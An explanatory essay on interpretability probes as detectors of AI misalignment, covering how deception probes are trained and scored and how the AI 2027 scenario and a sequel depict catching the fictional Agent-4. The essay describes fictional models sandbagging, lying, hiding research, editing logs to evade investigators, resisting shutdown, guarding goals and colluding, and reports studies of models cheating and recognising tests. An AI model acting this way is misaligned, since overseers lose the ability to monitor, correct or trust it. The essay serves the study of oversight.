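# Interpretability Probes as the Detector of Misalignment in AI Scenarios

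## What probes are and how scenarios use them

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that detects one property of a language model from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a score from a weighted sum of the activations. A deception probe gives a high score when the activations behind a response resemble those behind known deceptive responses. Safety researchers want to use probes as monitors, partly because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second model that checks all of the first one's output, as *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out.

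Probes also appear in scenarios about advanced AI. In some of these, the plot depends on researchers looking inside a model and finding signs that it is deceiving them. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, probes help expose a fictional model called Agent-4, and the story then splits into two endings. Whether such a discovery could happen as written depends on what probes measure, how often they are wrong and what people do with the results.

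### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's ways of measuring alignment: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. A fixed test tells us about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently.

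Recent models often recognise tests but seldom mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised that it was being tested in 80 percent of cases, up from 72 percent for the previous model, but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six smaller open-weight models. In each model, a simple probe could tell test prompts from real user conversations better than chance, though the separation was sometimes modest. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs on test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The model that judged the outputs may have missed some signs of awareness, because the researchers had told it to choose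 the lower category when in doubt. They also mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because it voiced its awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Awareness of being tested may change what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a staged task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice told it, in one extra line, that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This result comes from one line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated at a rate near zero in almost every environment of peralice's wider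 benchmark and then exploited the flaws of an ordinary programming task, so the benchmark alone would have made the model look more honest than it was.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse in tests than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on safety tests and on similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Stating only that a test was under way made no significant difference, but stating an objective for the test moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that objective was correct. Evaluation awareness therefore makes behaviour under test a poorer guide to behaviour elsewhere, and it is hard to know in advance whether a test will overstate or understate bad behaviour.

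The problem is worse in a scenario, because the fictional model is more capable and may have a reason to pass the tests. In *AI 2027*, the test results of an earlier model, Agent-3, are equally consistent with it having absorbed its developer's rules and with it plotting and waiting for a chance to act. More tests of the same sort cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Evidence from inside the model might, if the computation that produces a deliberate lie differs from the one that produces an honest answer.

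### How a linear probe is made

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that shows the steps clearly.

The researchers start with about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They run each statement through the model twice, once after instructing it to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructing it to pretend to be a deceptive one. In both passes, they insert the statement as if the model had written it, so only the instruction differs. They label the honest pass 0 and the deceptive pass 1.

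Next, Natarajan and colleagues record the model's activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They copy this vector at one layer (layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model) for every token of the response except the last five. They leave those out because the end of the sentence determines whether the statement is true, and they want the probe to detect the effect of the instruction instead.

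Then they fit the classifier. For an activation vector $x$, the probe's score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that make the following quantity as small as possible over the $n$ labelled examples:

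$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The sum grows quickly when the probe gives a confident score for the wrong label. The researchers add a penalty on large weights, since a probe with thousands of weights and only 200 training statements could otherwise memorise the statements.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a new vector lies along it. An even simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) test this "mass-mean" probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* alongside logistic regression, the method described above. Heidari and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness probe in much the same way from just 16 pairs of prompts.

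To score a new response, the researcher runs it through the model, records the activations at the same layer and averages them over the tokens. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, and the response's average was $x = (0.9, 0.3)$. The weighted sum is $1.8 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 1$, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.73. The probe flags the response if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

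Averaging can hide a single false sentence in a long, otherwise honest report, because that sentence hardly changes the mean. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses only the last token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has by then committed to an honest or a deceptive strategy. Hollinsworth and colleagues often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply, and take the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. They also train larger probes that combine many tokens and six layers.

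### False positives, recall and AUROC

Suppose a probe has scored ten responses whose true labels the researchers know. The numbers are invented.

| Responses | Scores |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Deceptive | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe wrongly flags one of the five honest responses, so its false positive rate is 20 percent. It flags four of the five deceptive responses, so its recall, the share of deceptive responses it catches, is 80 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false positive rate to zero but also lowers recall to 60 percent. At a threshold of 0.25, the probe catches every deceptive response but wrongly flags two of the five honest ones.

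AUROC summarises the ranking and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. The five deceptive and five honest responses here form 25 pairs. The deceptive response at 0.30 scores above three honest ones, the one at 0.55 scores above four, and the other three score above all five. That makes 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. A random ranking would be expected to give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

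A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many deceptive runs at the thresholds a monitor would need. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, reached an AUROC of 0.979 at detecting falsification. It caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it allowed 1 percent. The probe usually scored deceptive runs above neutral turns, but a few neutral turns scored very high, so a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all neutral turns also excluded many deceptive runs.

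Recall alone can be misleading, because a probe that flags everything has a recall of 100 percent. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic probe that flagged 76 percent of one set of multiple-choice lies at the default threshold of 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.31, which means that it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

The honest sample also has to be large enough to support the claimed false positive rate. With five honest responses, the smallest observable rate above zero is 20 percent, so a claim about a 1 percent rate needs at least hundreds of honest responses.

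### What a deception probe learns to detect

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different configurations to see which design choice most affected performance. The choice of paired honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. How the designer represents deception in the instructions therefore matters far more than these other choices, and "deception" can mean several different things.

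An AI agent might have to report whether a piece of software passed its tests. If it misreads the log and reports a pass, it makes a false statement by mistake. People also call this kind of error a hallucination when the model has made the content up. If the log clearly shows a failure and the agent reports a pass anyway, it lies. If it lists only the tests that passed so that the reviewer will approve the release, every sentence is true, but the agent is still engaging in strategic deception, because it is trying to make someone believe something false in order to get a result.

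Adversarial misalignment is a property of the model, while the other three are properties of particular responses. An adversarially misaligned model has goals that differ from its developer's and knowingly works against the developer to pursue them. It could report the test results honestly all year, because honest reports earn it trust. A model can also lie without being adversarially misaligned. *AI 2027* describes Agent-3, which flatters users and covers up failures, as misaligned "but not adversarially so", and reserves the adversarial label for Agent-4.

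Hollinsworth and colleagues train on what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and it excludes true but misleading statements, though a statement that happens to be true can still count if the model believes it is false. They accept any of three grounds for saying what a model believes: the conversation contains clear evidence, such as the test log; the model gives a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model's training could only have succeeded if the model absorbed the fact.

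Their 163,016 training transcripts rely on the first ground, since anyone can check those labels from the text. Cases are harder when the text doesn't settle the label. For example, two models may deny having a certain hidden goal in identical words, but only the model that has the goal is lying. Readers can't tell the two apart from the transcripts, which is why access to activations is most attractive in this case.

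The instruction-pair recipe instead labels examples by whether the model had been told to be deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the resulting probes as detecting deceptive intent rather than the content of what the model writes. Moustafa and colleagues add examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, so some of their training data goes beyond plainly contradicting a fact.

None of these training sets has examples labeled "adversarially misaligned". Training a probe on that label would require many models that researchers know are working against their developers, and many they know are not. The nearest substitute is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. A scenario in which a probe exposes a scheming model therefore relies on inferring the model's character from the responses or thoughts that the probe flags.

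### What a scenario claims

A scenario describes one concrete course of events in enough detail that a reader can dispute each step. It is not a probability estimate. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but it calls its story "one of many possible futures". The year in its title was its single most likely year for AGI at publication, and its median estimates were somewhat later. Adding events also makes a story less likely as a whole. If a story needs five events, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence happens about a third of the time.

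Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the darker ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branch point, the event after which the endings diverge, and wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. Having two endings doesn't mean they are equally likely, and they don't recommend either as a plan. The branches are useful for comparison because when two endings share the same evidence about a model, the difference between them must come from something other than that evidence.

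A story in which probes expose a misaligned model needs five steps to hold.

1. The activations must carry a signal, some difference between deceptive and honest processing that a probe can read.
2. The error rate must be tolerable. A probe that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses produces 10,000 false alarms for every million honest responses it reads.
3. Researchers must be able to get from flagged responses to a verdict on the whole model, and rule out that it was role-playing, say, or thinking about deception for a legitimate task.
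4. The signal must survive training. Developers keep changing the model, and if they reward it for responses that the probe passes, it may become honest or may come to deceive in a way the probe cannot read.
5. Someone with the authority to restrict or shut down the model must decide to act, possibly at great cost and while colleagues argue that the alarms are false.

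## How Agent-4 is caught in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind during the main events. OpenBrain wants its models to follow a document of goals and rules called the Spec, but its researchers can't set a model's goals directly. They can only train the model and then look for signs that it has adopted the Spec.

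In March 2027 OpenBrain changes how its models think, which makes them much harder to check. Earlier models reasoned in text that people could read, called a chain of thought. The new model, Agent-3, also reasons by passing vectors of several thousand numbers from its late layers back to its early ones. AI 2027 calls this neuralese and estimates that it might carry over 1,000 times more information per step than text, because one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits, roughly the size of a single number in such a vector. People can't read neuralese, so researchers must either ask the model to summarise its own thoughts, which is little help if they suspect it of lying, or study the vectors with interpretability tools.

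Probes become important in the story because, after this change, researchers can no longer look for misalignment by reading the AI's reasoning in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. If so, they write, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

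### The probes built for Agent-3

In April 2027 OpenBrain's safety team tries to align Agent-3. As one of several checks on the result, the team trains probes on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against humans, placing backdoors in code and trying to persuade humans to give the model more power. It then runs the probes on Agent-3 during the model's everyday work inside the company. This is an advantage over staged tests, where Agent-3 may behave better than it does in real work.

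*AI 2027* later calls such detectors defection probes, a term from research at Anthropic. Unlike the deception probes described earlier, a defection probe should signal that a model is about to act against its developers, whether or not it is lying at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify how OpenBrain collects its examples, so it is unclear whether the probes learn to recognise a real plot by Agent-3 or only text about plotting.

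The team also tries bottom-up interpretability, working out how the model computes its answers from its individual parts. If this succeeded, it could reveal the model's goals, which a probe can't. But Agent-3 has trillions of parameters, and the team identifies only some of the circuits it uses to retrieve knowledge and store memories. By the time of Agent-4, the approach has failed outright because the work is too hard even for Agent-3. The probes, by contrast, "sort of work", according to the expandable box "Alignment over time".

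Two other checks, honeypots and model organisms, come up again later. In a honeypot, the team might tell Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave, then watch whether its answers change. By this point the models are clever enough to guess that OpenBrain may be using honeypots. A model organism is a model that the team makes adversarial and then tries to repair with its usual alignment methods. The methods fail on the worst cases, which pretend to be aligned during training and testing but behave very differently once deployed.

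### Two anomalies in September 2027

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets a huge amount of further training, mostly on long and difficult tasks. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. *AI 2027* treats the copies as a single collective. The collective is adversarially misaligned and plans to build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

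In the meantime, Agent-4 mostly does honest work, because OpenBrain would notice if it stopped being useful and would train that behaviour away. It sabotages only a narrow range of work by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. It sandbags on the small fraction of alignment research that it expects to solve the problem or expose its plans, and on capabilities research that would lead to its own replacement.

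The ordinary tests, which Agent-3 runs, miss Agent-4's misalignment. The honeypots and model organisms are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 can tell when it is being tested and behaves well. Agent-3 also doesn't carefully consider whether its results give the humans an accurate picture.

Agent-3 finds the first anomaly when it adds noise to the internal workings of copies of Agent-4 and they do better on some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse. But if the model is using some of its computation to subtly sabotage a task, noise can disrupt the sabotage, and the work may improve.

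The improvement in Agent-4's alignment work when noise is added is informative only in comparison with other tasks. If noise improved its work on every task, the likely explanation would be a general quirk of the model. Noise doesn't help on most other tasks, which suggests something unusual about the alignment work. According to a footnote, Agent-4 anticipated this test and also sandbagged on some miscellaneous tasks that it expected the researchers to use for comparison, but it guessed the wrong ones. If it had guessed correctly, noise would presumably have improved both sets of results and the difference might have disappeared, so OpenBrain got this evidence partly by luck.

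The second anomaly comes from the probes, which indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about AI takeover and deception "quite a lot". Many of these flags mean little, because Agent-4 does alignment research, such as designing tests for deception, and has to think about these topics to do it. The suspicious flags appear during other work, such as speeding up code, when a copy has no obvious reason to think about deceiving its developers.

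To use this distinction, OpenBrain needs to know what each flagged copy was working on and whether the task called for such thoughts. The second is hard to judge because, by September, people can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing.

### No smoking gun

Either anomaly alone could be an ordinary oddity of AI work, where some prompts give better results than others for unknown reasons. In *AI 2027*, the combination makes the researchers think Agent-4 is working against them. This is reasonable, because the two methods measure different things. A badly trained probe might produce many false flags, but it wouldn't make noisy copies of Agent-4 better at alignment research.

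The researchers' third argument comes from the model organisms, which provide reasonably clear evidence that an adversarially misaligned model would stay misaligned through OpenBrain's training and that the company wouldn't be able to tell. This doesn't show that Agent-4 is such a model, but it weakens the most natural defence of Agent-4, which is that it passed its tests.

Their opponents reply that defection probes and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are both prone to false positives. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure datacentre.

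"Alignment over time" concedes that "for all OpenBrain knows, all the red flags are false positives", and this objection is hard to answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no error rate for the probes and no count of the flags, so nobody can tell whether Agent-4 sets off the probes more often than an honest model would. An honest model doing the same work would provide a baseline, but OpenBrain has no model at Agent-4's level that it knows to be honest.

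The argument that Agent-4 is under control is weaker. In a footnote's rough calculation, a monitor that takes a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4 can check about a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes if OpenBrain gives it 1 percent of the company's total compute. A forward pass is a single run of the network that produces one step of output. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, so it depends for its security on the system it is trying to control. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic and look for security holes, which other copies patch.

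Kokotajlo and colleagues are also unsure that any of this evidence would turn up. In a footnote to the sentence where Agent-4 is caught, they call it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, especially at coding and AI research, and they don't know how much effort or expertise a leading company would devote to looking for scheming. They give OpenBrain about ten researchers in its restricted inner group with at least a year's experience of work on aligning superhuman systems, but say the real level of effort could be significantly higher or lower.

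AI 2027 also says it is unclear how much Agent-4 would have to scheme. In the story it sandbags on some tasks and lies about some of its research, but it might be able to align Agent-5 to itself with much less of either. This matters for the probes because a model that rarely needs to think about deception gives a probe few chances to catch it, however accurate the probe is. The detection in September is therefore an assumption of the story, and AI 2027 itself says it could easily fail.

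### From the memo to the vote

The alignment researchers write an internal memo explaining their concerns. The safety team wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until the team can run more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but *AI 2027* describes the evidence so far as circumstantial, and a pause could let DeepCent take the lead.

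In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reports the warning signs along with evaluations of Agent-4's ability to help make bioweapons, persuade people and automate most white-collar jobs. The article causes a public backlash. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House is also worried about job losses and the power of a single private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

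The leak changes who makes the decision but adds no new evidence about Agent-4. The committee hears much the same argument that OpenBrain's leaders heard in September. The concerned researchers want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They say years of progress are happening in weeks, the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The CEO, while pretending to be neutral, suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring so that OpenBrain can continue at almost full speed.

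The story splits at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and some quick fixes make the warning signs go away without solving the problem. In the slowdown ending, they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them changing sides would reverse the result.

Everything before the vote is the same in both endings, including the noise results, the probe readings and the memo, so the committee that votes to slow down has no additional evidence from the probes. *AI 2027* attributes its decision to "immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". The probes help start the argument about Agent-4 but can't settle it, because the same readings are compatible with either vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues do think slowing down is the better choice.

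### The proof comes after the vote

Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately, because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. It first locks the shared memory bank, which had let the half a million copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts without writing them out. The copies now have to message each other in English on Slack, which makes it harder for them to coordinate and leaves a written record that weaker models and humans can read.

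Agent-4 reacts by mostly sticking to its assigned tasks. But it has already told many lies, and many copies have to invent new ones to keep the old ones believable. The alignment team looks for these lies using weaker models, which are fast enough to read all of Slack, and then uses what it finds to train a new lie detector.

According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain already had lie detectors "trained in the usual ways", but the companies ignored them because their false positive rate was so high. The new detector has better training data, since it is trained on lies that Agent-4 told for its own purposes during its own work. Researchers usually have to use lies that they told a model to produce.

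Such data would plausibly reduce false alarms, though the story gives no figure for the new detector either. The data is also probably biased, because the weaker models can only find lies they can recognise. A detector trained on those lies might learn what Agent-4's clumsier lies look like and miss the better ones. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the detector reads activations or only text.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. They re-examine Agent-4's research into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate each one and ask them all the same questions about this research. A footnote suggests they might also make partly random changes to a version's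 weights while questioning it.

The isolated versions of Agent-4 all settle on the simplest strategy. They claim the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand and give explanations that nobody can follow. This might work on other people, but the questioners are interpretability experts who keep asking about the details. Because the versions can't communicate to agree on a detailed story, their lies contradict each other.

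Police use much the same method when they question suspects in separate rooms. If two answers conflict, at least one must be false, and researchers can see this without trusting a classifier, as they would have to with a probe. Contradictions alone wouldn't prove that Agent-4 was lying, since language models also contradict themselves by mistake, so the alignment team then checks Agent-4's earlier statements with the new lie detector.

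The researchers then find a motive that explains the lies, the sandbagging and the suspicious thoughts together. Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, and it has been hiding its discoveries so that it can use them to align the next model to itself. The discoveries are difficult but not completely beyond human understanding. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, such as Agent-3, to continue the work. According to another footnote, the evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leaders and would be "far more than enough" for most people.

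*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, summarises this ending in one sentence: OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and proceeds to shut it down. The summary is correct but leaves out the committee's vote, which comes before OpenBrain knows anything for certain. The committee decides on inconclusive evidence, and its decision leads to the memory lock, the readable messages, the outside experts and the separate questioning. In the race ending, Agent-4 has told the same lies by the time of the vote, but nobody carries out the investigation that would expose them.

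The memory lock is also a weak point in the story. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has good reason to prevent the lock, yet it apparently neither foresees nor stops it. Perhaps the committee acts before Agent-4 learns of the decision, or Agent-4 is far better at AI research than at internal politics. Either would explain the failure, but the slowdown ending would then depend on one more thing going right before the decisive evidence can appear.

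### Reading Safer-1's thoughts

After the shutdown, the alignment team has enough people to explore dozens of research ideas at once. It puts the most resources into what the AI Futures Project calls faithful chain of thought. The team makes the models think in English again and avoids training those thoughts to look nice, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts could learn to write them while planning something else.

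OpenBrain then builds a new model, Safer-1, on the earlier pretraining of Agent-2 and removes the neuralese. It adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's thoughts so that a code hidden in the exact choice of words is less likely to survive. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Although OpenBrain has just caught Agent-4 trying to corrupt its successor, it still uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1. According to a footnote, it does this because humans can no longer keep up without Agent-4, and it believes that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

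Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same as before and rewards the same bad habits. But people can now generally follow its thinking by reading its chain of thought, so they would quickly notice any substantial plotting. They can also see in more detail how it is misaligned, which a probe's score wouldn't show. AI 2027 doesn't mention using probes to oversee Safer-1, although they first raised suspicions about Agent-4's thoughts. OpenBrain gives up speed for this transparency, since Safer-1 accelerates AI research only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold that Agent-4 could achieve.

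In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, describes the way AIs communicate as pivotal and links neuralese with the misalignment branch. In the full scenario, though, the AIs start using neuralese in March 2027, seven months before the branches separate. Both endings therefore begin with neuralese in use, and only the slowdown ending removes it.

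Readable thoughts also help OpenBrain make a better model. The team tries many training methods, reads each resulting model's thoughts to check them against the Spec, and discards the methods that fail. It has to train and identify many misaligned models this way before it produces Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned, in January 2028.

Humans lose the ability to read the model's thoughts directly with Safer-3, which uses a more advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's. Safer-2 can still read them. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human in every field. Tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch adversarial misalignment, but AIs wrote most of those tests. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, the team won't find out until it is too late.

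## Scenarios where the internal evidence is ambiguous, falsified or missing

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets from doubtful probe readings to proof because the committee votes to slow down and the investigation that follows succeeds. Other scenarios begin with similar worries about a model but never reach proof, because experts disagree about what the evidence means, the model tampers with it, or nobody can read the model's thoughts.

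### NeuroMorph's deception probes

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. In smaller changes, alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AIs' ability to persuade and manipulate people matters more. The scenario depicts the events its main author thinks most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped choose the events, broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

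NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 reasons partly in neuralese. A hospital network asks it to update a software library that helps dispense medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from its logs and reasoning traces that it knew an overdose was possible but went ahead without telling the engineers. According to a footnote, it was optimising for speed, the strategy that had earned the most reward in training, so it hid the risk without having any plan against NeuroMorph.

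The researchers can discover this without a probe, because they have a record they can read and they know from the deaths which decision to look at. A monitor meant to prevent such deaths has to pick out the decision beforehand, from among all the harmless ones.

NeuroMorph's safety team then finds a wider problem. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it instead of doing the task as they intended, had appeared to decline, but much of the decline came from the behaviour becoming subtler and harder to catch. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its compute from 4 to 9 percent, compared with 7 percent at Elaris and 3 percent at OpenBrain. It has particular success scaling up deception probes, which "cheaply flag suspicious behavior during inference", meaning while the model is running. The probes also help evaluate the model and elicit latent knowledge,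 meaning things the model knows but may not report.

After a round of alignment training, NeuroMorph starts using a new model, Neuro-3, internally. The training seems to have worked, but the company can't rule out that the misalignment has "grown even more subtle". It has good reason to worry, because a decline in visible bad behaviour has just misled it. If the probes raise fewer alarms after the training, Neuro-3 may be more honest, or it may deceive in ways that the probes don't detect. The AI Futures Project gives no error rate for the probes and doesn't specify whether NeuroMorph used the probes' scores in the training. NeuroMorph leaves the question open because OpenBrain's lead is growing and NeuroMorph feels it has no time for paranoia.

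Elaris is more cautious at first. It experiments with neuralese, finds that the opaque reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and keeps its models thinking in text. By the summer of 2027, text is so much less efficient than neuralese that Elaris is falling further behind despite its compute advantage. It then uses NeuroMorph's newest interpretability research to train Elara-3, a neuralese model without the misaligned behaviour of Elaris's earlier experiments. All three companies now run models whose reasoning people can't fully read.

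Elara-3 really is aligned in the story, and the main author gives some of the credit to an earlier model, Elara-2. Honesty training had worked on Elara-2, so it was truthful about its own behaviour and its developers noticed when its alignment began to drift. He calls this feedback loop brittle. He also acknowledges that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project's team. The good outcome at Elaris is weak support for probes, since it also depends on a model that was already honest.

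### Two AIs test each other

The warning signs about Agent-4 accumulate in September, as they do in AI 2027, and a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo on October 10. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, with Elara-3 as the joint flagship model. Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, and the executive branch demands more evidence, so the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other's alignment. No evidence against Elara-3 is as serious as the evidence against Agent-4, but according to a footnote, it would be bad practice not to audit the evaluator too.

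The Department of Energy supervises the tests. It obtains the complete memory banks and output logs of both models, then starts several copies of each and isolates them from the company's other copies so that they can't collude. In one week the AIs devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to design. They try to decode each other's neuralese memories, give each other real-world tasks while watching the reasoning and output for sabotage, and use interpretability techniques to look for intentional deception.

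Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. It is right, but the human scientists find the test results ambiguous. Before the tests, Agent-4 edited its behavioural logs to remove any decisive evidence against it. During the tests, it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions and reasoning.

Editing the logs is effective because the logs record what Agent-4 did during ordinary work. The Department of Energy can watch the isolated copies directly, but Agent-4 can recognise an evaluation and behave well in it, so what the investigators see may not be its normal behaviour.

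They also have the memory banks, and the AI Futures Project mentions no tampering with those. But Agent-4's memories are in neuralese, so people depend largely on Elara-3 to interpret them. Casting doubt on Elara-3 therefore helps Agent-4. Evidence against Elara-3 makes its interpretation of the memories less useful as evidence, though it doesn't make Agent-4 any more trustworthy, since both could be misaligned.

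A probe built by people could reduce this dependence, because they could check how it was trained and wouldn't have to rely on either model to report the score. NeuroMorph's probes would be an obvious candidate, since Elaris now owns the company, but the story doesn't mention them in the tests. They might not have settled the matter, because NeuroMorph developed them for its own models and nobody would know their false positive rate on Agent-4.

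The main author thinks that an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest, because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". The outside experts in AI 2027's slowdown ending rely on the same principle when they question isolated versions of Agent-4 and find contradictions. But he claims this advantage only "in the limit", and the investigators here have a week. A false story holds up until someone who can recognise its holes finds them. Further testing helps later on, as Elara-3 looks more and more trustworthy and tests of Agent-3 suggest that it may be misaligned as well.

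### A verdict of "more likely than not"

The Department of Energy, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other experts combine their assessments in a report. Based on this report, the White House decides that it can't allow an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" to keep operating. Taken literally, this standard requires only a probability above 50 percent, far less than the proof that OpenBrain eventually obtains in AI 2027.

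The report also concludes that an adversarially misaligned model could probably "goal guard", meaning prevent further training from changing its goals. This would rule out the compromise that OpenBrain's CEO suggests in AI 2027, which relies on more safety training. If Agent-4 can resist that training, the developers' only hope of getting an aligned model is to train a new one by different methods, which means shutting down their most capable AI.

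The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. Elaris may keep using Elara-3 under extreme control protocols while the evaluation continues. Federal leaders know that a shutdown could make America lose the race with China, but they reason that if they race ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI will win instead of either country.

Ambiguous evidence is enough here partly because, according to the main author, the hospital deaths and rising unemployment have prepared the public and the government to respond more aggressively to the leaked memo. One reader who commented on the scenario doubts this and expects the evidence against Agent-4 to make headlines for a day and then disappear from the news. A shutdown also sets the United States back less than in AI 2027, because the country still has Elara-3.

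China's experts interpret the published results differently. They rely heavily on Deep-1, DeepCent's leading model, which is secretly working with Agent-4 and subtly steers them towards questioning the tests. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is, if anything, more deeply aligned than Elara-3. They suspect that the United States shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't support American hegemony.

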